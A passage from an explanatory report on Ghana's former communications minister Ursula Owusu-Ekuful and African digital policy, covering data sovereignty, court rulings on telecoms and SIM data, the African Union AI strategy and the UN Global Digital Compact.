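She told the workshop that it was crucial not to let the industry "develop organically", so she plainly wanted the state to set rules. In the remarks quoted, she did not say that data had to stay in Ghana. Thelma Quaye, a director at Smart Africa, told the same workshop that "data knows no borders" and that conflicting national rules were putting off investors. Smart Africa planned to help countries write their own rules first and then bring them together into a continental framework.

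Owusu-Ekuful spoke about data sovereignty more directly in July 2024, at a symposium in Accra on making mobile money work across African borders. *Minister joins Africa Prosperity Networks symposium* (2024), from Ghana's Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, confirms that she attended on 5 July. Commey and Mumuni give the fullest account in *Digital literacy necessary in advancing mobile interoperability in Africa*. They paraphrase her as saying that compatible systems would promote data sovereignty "on the African continent". She said those behind the mobile money drive should be concerned with how data is stored and used, who can see it and "who has control over it".

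She urged every country to pass a data protection law, but wanted the laws to be flexible enough for countries to pool data regionally. Ghana, Benin, Senegal and Togo were already in a Smart Africa pilot for registering SIM cards across borders. She said countries could also share medical records, so that patients could get treatment when they moved from one country to another.

Strict localisation would hinder all this. Evidence from the symposium suggests that Owusu-Ekuful understood sovereignty as African control over African data, even if the data left Ghana. Her ministry's draft AI strategy supports this reading, since it recommends partnerships with "world-class" cloud companies as well as national data centres. In the WSIS statement, the director mentioned a cloud service for people worried about data being in or out of the country, but the transcript is too garbled to show which he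 preferred.

A flexible law may be harder to enforce, though, and Owusu-Ekuful did not say what should happen if one country in the pool had a weak regulator.

### What the courts found

Ghana's record under Owusu-Ekuful was already in dispute when her ministry described its safeguards to the WSIS Forum. In 2018 two citizens sued the ministry over a platform for monitoring telecoms traffic that a private company, Kelni GVG, was to run. The industry's trade body said the platform could "record, monitor or tap into the content" of calls and messages, Global Voices reported. Officials defended it as a way to check that phone companies paid their taxes. The trade body's statement was about what the platform could do and is not evidence that anyone listened in.

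Kelni GVG was also involved in the case the government lost. In 2020 President Akufo-Addo ordered phone companies to hand over subscribers' personal information, which Kelni GVG would hold for Covid-19 contact tracing. Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer, sued two phone companies, Kelni GVG, the National Communications Authority and the attorney general. In July 2021 the High Court found a breach of privacy and gave the government 14 days to delete the data, according to Citi Newsroom's *Stop collecting personal details of mobile phone subscribers* (2021).

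Reports differ on how much the judge ruled unlawful. The Media Foundation for West Africa, a free-expression group, reported that the order itself violated the right to privacy. But Asaase Radio's *Network subscribers case demand for mobile money details unlawful High Court* reported that the judge accepted the request for contact-tracing details and ruled only against the demand for mobile money details. The narrower version is more likely. According to CYRILLA's *Francis Kwarteng Arthur -vrs- Ghana Telecom Ltd. & 4 Others* (2023), a later appeal raised the question of whether the court could order the government to amend the instrument, and there would have been little to amend if the judge had struck it all down.

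The High Court ordered the regulator, Vodafone and Kelni GVG to pay Arthur GH¢20,000 each. It also put the regulator in charge of supervising the deletion, MyJoyOnline (2021) reported. The regulator challenged the damages, according to *Francis Kwarteng Arthur vrs Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd* (Ghana Court of Appeal, 2023). CYRILLA, a database of digital rights cases, lists the February 2023 outcome as upholding the lower court.

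The attorney general defended the government by saying the data was for contact tracing in an emergency. The president, not Owusu-Ekuful, issued the order. But the regulator for her own sector had to pay damages, and a private lawyer, rather than the Data Protection Commission, brought the case.

The courts ruled more favourably on a policy that was her own. Owusu-Ekuful had made the national identity card, the Ghana Card, the only document people could use to register a SIM, and subscribers who missed the deadline risked losing their connection. One High Court judge held that re-registration was lawful and in the public interest, according to MyJoyOnline. Another found no proof that the regulator had acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers, Class FM's *SIM re-registration* reported. Owusu-Ekuful also defended the policy on legal grounds, saying the law imposed an obligation to register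 SIM cards, Graphic Online reported. Regulations from 2011 do forbid companies to activate an unregistered SIM. Her defence answers the charge that she had no power to act, but not the question of how safe subscribers' data would be.

The case of a customer, Elorm Kwami Gorni, later showed how the system could fail. Someone had used his Ghana Card details to open and run a mobile money wallet without his consent. Owusu-Ekuful had told the Bucharest conference that the card would prevent this kind of identity theft. The Court of Appeal rejected his privacy claim in February 2025 for lack of evidence, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to one a year later, according to Modern Ghana's *Ghana's Supreme Court Strengthens Privacy Rights in Landmark SIM Registration Case*.

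The Supreme Court found that Vodafone had not checked identities properly and awarded Gorni GH¢10,000, according to the news site YEN's *Vodafone Ghana Breached Customer’s Privacy Using Ghana Card Details*. The finding was against the company, not the ministry. Vodafone had argued that it only collected the details as an agent and that the National Communications Authority owned and managed the registration database, according to the court's *Elorm Kwami Gorni vrs Vodafone Ghana Limited & 2 Ors*.

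## The African Union AI strategy and the Global Digital Compact, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 African governments adopted the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, and in September the UN's members agreed the Global Digital Compact, which provides for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Owusu-Ekuful was still Ghana's minister, but she is not known to have commented on the AI strategy or on the African Digital Compact, the statement of digital priorities that ministers endorsed with it. She spoke at the UN the day after governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, but mentioned neither it nor AI. Some of her positions overlap with these texts, but that is not evidence that she influenced them.

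### How the African Union adopted the strategy

The strategy goes back to 2019, when African communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked member states to form a working group on AI, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The group was to study a common African position on AI, training across the continent, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. Ministers approved an outline in November 2023. The Executive Council then told the union's staff to speed up the full version, and online consultations followed in April 2024.

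More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 and unanimously endorsed the strategy and the African Digital Compact. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024) calls the two texts Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact. The release does not quote Owusu-Ekuful or list who attended.

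African officials had been preparing for the UN negotiations for at least a year. At a consultation in Cape Town in July 2023, with participants from 32 countries, Fayaz King of the UN technology envoy's office said Africa should be "not just a provider of data to a small group of entities". Léon Juste Ibombo, a minister from the Republic of the Congo, wanted developers to train AI models on more than English and Chinese. Modern Ghana does not name Owusu-Ekuful among the speakers.

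The African Union's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. Ghana's role as host is not evidence of Owusu-Ekuful's influence, because the union's founding treaty gives council seats to foreign ministers unless a government designates someone else. Ghana's seat would normally have gone to Shirley Ayorkor Botchwey, then foreign minister. The strategy's acknowledgements name dozens of contributors, including Olivier Gakwaya of Smart Africa, but not Owusu-Ekuful.

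### Aims and safeguards

The African Union set fifteen objectives for 2030. It wants governments and companies to use more AI, especially in farming, health, education and climate adaptation. It also wants member states to build up the electricity, broadband, computing power, data and skills that AI needs, and to attract investment.

The economic case for the strategy is weak. It cites a PwC estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy, "or 6% of the continent's GDP". But $1.5 trillion is 6 per cent of $25 trillion, and the strategy elsewhere puts the continent's GDP at about $3.4 trillion. It also says that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

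They are more careful about risks. They expect data centres to use scarce water and energy, and biased systems to worsen discrimination. They warn of lost jobs, breaches of privacy, manipulated elections and unlawful surveillance. They also fear that AI developers will appropriate indigenous knowledge, or leave it out and let it fade.

The safeguards start with laws that many countries already have, on data protection, consumer rights, competition and access to information. Governments would apply or amend these before looking for gaps. The drafters suggest the gaps may include standards for AI that public bodies buy and the approval of AI as a medical device. They want independent institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people redress. Public registers would list the AI systems in use, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. A regional ethics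 board would review research groups' applications to build large new systems that could significantly affect African societies.

These proposals would help the patients in the Accra hospital case much more than Opinion 4 of the 2021 forum. The ethics board would probably never see a product as small as the tuberculosis system, but a medical regulator could demand evidence that the system works on Ghanaian patients before any hospital bought it. A patient with a missed diagnosis could look the system up in a register and complain.

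The strategy doesn't bind governments, so all of this depends on them passing laws and paying for the institutions. A company that trains a model in California also has no duty to apply to the board, and a group that expects a refusal has good reason not to apply.

### Owusu-Ekuful at the Summit of the Future

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In its opening, they recognised that new technologies bring risks, "some of which are not yet fully known", and that developing countries have limited resources to close digital divides. They agreed on an international scientific panel and a global policy dialogue for AI. According to eTrade for all's *UN Summit of the Future*, they also agreed to make data more open and made the first global commitment to data governance.

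Asante (2024) reported in *Ghana committed to Pact for the Future* that Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, affirmed the government's support for the whole package. Two days before the Global Digital Compact was adopted, the Broadband Commission (2024), of which Owusu-Ekuful was a member, urged governments and companies to help carry it out. This was a collective appeal, so it is only weak evidence of her own view.

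On 23 September, Owusu-Ekuful told a session on digital divides that access to digital technology was "no longer a luxury for the privileged few" but a human right. She said Ghana could not afford to close the gap alone and needed partners to connect its remaining communities within about four years. She asked for cheaper devices and more internet exchange points, where local networks swap traffic directly. Without one, a message between two people in Accra may travel through Europe, which makes data more expensive.

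She ended by saying that developing countries need "flexible and affordable financing instruments", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(Interactive Dialogue 3) Summit of the Future* (2024). The session's summary lists infrastructure financing in low-income countries as an unresolved issue.

The organisers had asked delegations with long statements to read out a summary and submit the full text, so a written version may have covered AI. But other speakers with the same three minutes did mention it. Ireland's deputy prime minister, Micheál Martin, warned that AI could amplify disinformation, and Saudi Arabia's minister, Abdullah Alswaha, said it could narrow or widen the gap between countries. Aminata Zerbo-Sabané of Burkina Faso did not discuss AI, but she welcomed the Global Digital Compact. She also wanted to balance the regulation of private companies against state sovereignty,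 and said poorer countries should share in the tax revenue from "digital giants".

Nafisah Mahama, the director of Ghana's Information Services Department, spoke for Ghana in place of Owusu-Ekuful at a ministerial side event on AI and human rights in New York that week. Mahama said AI "must be used to foster inclusive governance and empower citizens", according to GhanaWeb's *Ghana emphasises importance of ethical AI governance at UN General Assembly* (2024). The article, which the department supplied, adds that Ghana was developing an AI governance framework that put ethics and human rights first, and describes an AI-assisted online system for requesting information from public bodies.

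### Access, data and a part in making the rules

Owusu-Ekuful's views were closest to the African Union's on internet access. The African Union's AI strategy says that the share of Africans using the internet rose from 20 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2023, but that this is still too low to support AI development. It attributes the low share to cost, poor skills and a lack of appealing content. Owusu-Ekuful had raised all three problems, though mostly without reference to AI.

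The African Union goes further on what should happen once people are online. It wants Africans to build AI systems as well as use them, and notes that all the world's supercomputers are in 30 countries. A fast network lets a clinic in Accra use a foreign company's diagnostic system, but building a competing system takes computing power, data and engineers. Owusu-Ekuful came closest to this position in New York, when she said the transfer of technology and knowledge to young Ghanaians was "non-negotiable" because it would reduce dependence on foreign expertise.

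The strategy's principles call for African countries to be able to "self-manage their data and AI" and to use "regulated data flows" between them. Two weeks before the Executive Council met, Owusu-Ekuful had made a very similar argument at a symposium on mobile money, calling for African control over data and laws flexible enough for countries to pool it. The resemblance may come from Smart Africa, which contributed to the strategy and had worked with her ministry. The drafters also knew of Ghana's work, since the strategy lists the country among six with draft data strategies.

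The African Union wants governments to publish more of their data so that universities and companies can train AI on it, and the Global Digital Compact also favours openness. Owusu-Ekuful's ministry had described a more controlled version, the "national data market", at the WSIS Forum in 2022. Open data is worth most to whoever has the computers to use it. If Ghana published its chest scans without patients' names, a start-up in Accra could train a system to detect tuberculosis on them, but a large foreign company could probably do it sooner. Publishing the scans would also make it harder for Ghana to charge for them later.

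The African Union wants Africa to have a bigger role in global AI governance, which fits Owusu-Ekuful's 2022 complaint about the continent's marginalisation. The Global Digital Compact is more concrete than Opinion 4 about developing countries' part in making the rules, because governments named two bodies in which those countries could take part. Neither body can bind a government or a company, though one of them, a scientific panel, can influence what governments believe about AI.

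### Risks from AI systems

Owusu-Ekuful made her clearest known remarks on AI itself in Accra, when her ministry and UNESCO launched an assessment of how ready Ghana was to use AI ethically. "AI is designed to assist us, not replace us," she said, according to an undated report by MyJoyOnline. "The final decision always rests with the human, not the machine." She wanted Ghana to diagnose its weaknesses in AI as carefully as it had in cyber security. She also warned that poor infrastructure would leave many people behind as AI became part of everyday life.

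The principle of human control over AI has support in African institutions. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle. The African Union cites the resolution in its strategy. But Owusu-Ekuful's remark is wrong about how many AI systems work. For example, a lender can let software refuse a loan without anyone reading the application.

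Having a person decide may not be enough. A doctor with two hundred scans to check will probably accept most of the tuberculosis system's results, and may have no way of knowing whether it performs badly on Ghanaian patients unless someone has tested it. The African Union's proposals for device approval, incident registers and independent oversight address this problem, but Owusu-Ekuful's reported remarks do not.

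At the June 2024 ministers' meeting, Nthati Moorosi of Lesotho, who chaired the committee's bureau, spoke about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Moorosi said the world had to consider "the unique needs and contexts of Africa" when it addressed this problem. The subject does not appear in Owusu-Ekuful's known speeches.

The African Union does not report what Moorosi thought this would require. It matters whose intentions count, because a system could do exactly what its developer intended and still serve Ghanaian patients badly if the developer had never thought about them. Moorosi also called for equitable access and for Africa to develop its own technology, so the remark may have meant little more than that AI should suit African conditions. Still, it was about how AI systems behave, while Owusu-Ekuful spoke about who could use them and who should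 have the final say.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The African Union (2025) reports that its 2025 "AI for Africa" meeting built on the strategy and drew participants from over 40 countries, including heads of state.

The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Watson, in *From AI governance to human leadership*, described it as the first time all 193 member states met to discuss how to govern AI. That week's AI meetings in Geneva ran from 6 to 10 July, according to *Women's Leadership in AI* (Gómez Herazo, 2026).

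The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted researchers, regulators and others, including a participant from Meta, and sent the UN a list of requests for the dialogue. It asked for a global fund for computing power in poorer countries, a way for people to get redress when AI causes harm across borders, and travel funding for delegates who could not afford to attend. It also wanted Africans whose data and knowledge go into AI to receive a fair share of the value. This is also the health ministry's complaint in the Accra case, but Owusu-Ekuful is not known to have made it about AI.

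The Observatory did not want the dialogue to write "granular, prescriptive rules", because African countries need room to make their own. But it also asked for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a treaty, and for enforceable minimum standards set by the UN. These requests are compatible only if the global rules are few and deal with the worst abuses.

It was also blunt about Africa's own institutions, arguing that continental frameworks lack clear enforcement powers and that projects often start from nothing, run out of money and collapse before the next one begins. That is a serious warning for the Continental AI Strategy, which relies on new institutions in countries where data protection authorities are already short of money.

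### Samuel Nartey George and "data colonisation"

Ghana's government was using sharper language by then. At the 2025 Data Protection Africa Summit in Accra, Owusu-Ekuful's successor, Samuel Nartey George, warned of "a new version of colonisation which is data colonisation". He said that without effective data protection, Africans "might soon be discussing reparations", according to MyJoyOnline (2025).

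Owusu-Ekuful had complained about marginalisation and dependence, but there is no record of her using the term. The policy George drew from it was data protection. He argued that online shopping, digital payments and cross-border identity checks could not grow without it, because consumers would not trust them. Owusu-Ekuful had also called for data protection laws.

George also presented rapid AI adoption as a defence against data colonisation, according to Tech Africa News' *Ghana’s Minister Urges Urgent AI Adoption to Combat Data Colonisation* (2025). His appeal came shortly before a two-day course to teach government leaders the basics of AI and find uses for it in each ministry. Rapid adoption could backfire if ministries rush to buy foreign systems, because they may send more data abroad and find it harder to stop relying on the suppliers.

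It makes more sense for Ghana to build some AI systems itself. At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, Ghana highlighted work on language models in Twi, Ga and Nzema, according to the Media Foundation for West Africa. Owusu-Ekuful had asked for more online content in local languages in 2021, and George's government later applied the idea to AI.

Much else stayed the same. In December 2025 George told the UN that connectivity was a necessity "rather than a luxury", according to Oyerepa FM's *Ghana pushes for Universal Digital connectivity, ethical AI use*. Owusu-Ekuful had said something similar there the year before, but that doesn't necessarily mean he borrowed from her, since Eswatini's minister had used the same phrase straight after her speech. Mohammed's *Ghana commits to ethical AI use* (2025) reports that in the same address George committed Ghana to using AI ethically and described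 legal reforms. At the ITU's 2025 development conference, Ghana's speaker asked for help with cheaper data, digital skills and AI training, and promoted the country's Girls-in-ICT programmes, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communications.

Ghana also kept calling for everyone to have a say in digital policy, but did not always do this at home. The Media Foundation for West Africa knew of nobody from outside government in Ghana's ten-member delegation to the WSIS review in Geneva in July 2025.

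The clearest change was that Ghana's minister now treated AI as a subject in its own right. Togoh (2026) reported in *Africa must harness the dividends of AI to facilitate its development agenda* that in May 2026 George called for urgent policy action to make Ghana and Africa competitive in AI. Owusu-Ekuful has made no known public statement on AI since leaving office in January 2025, so it is unclear whether she shares her successor's urgency or his view of data colonisation.
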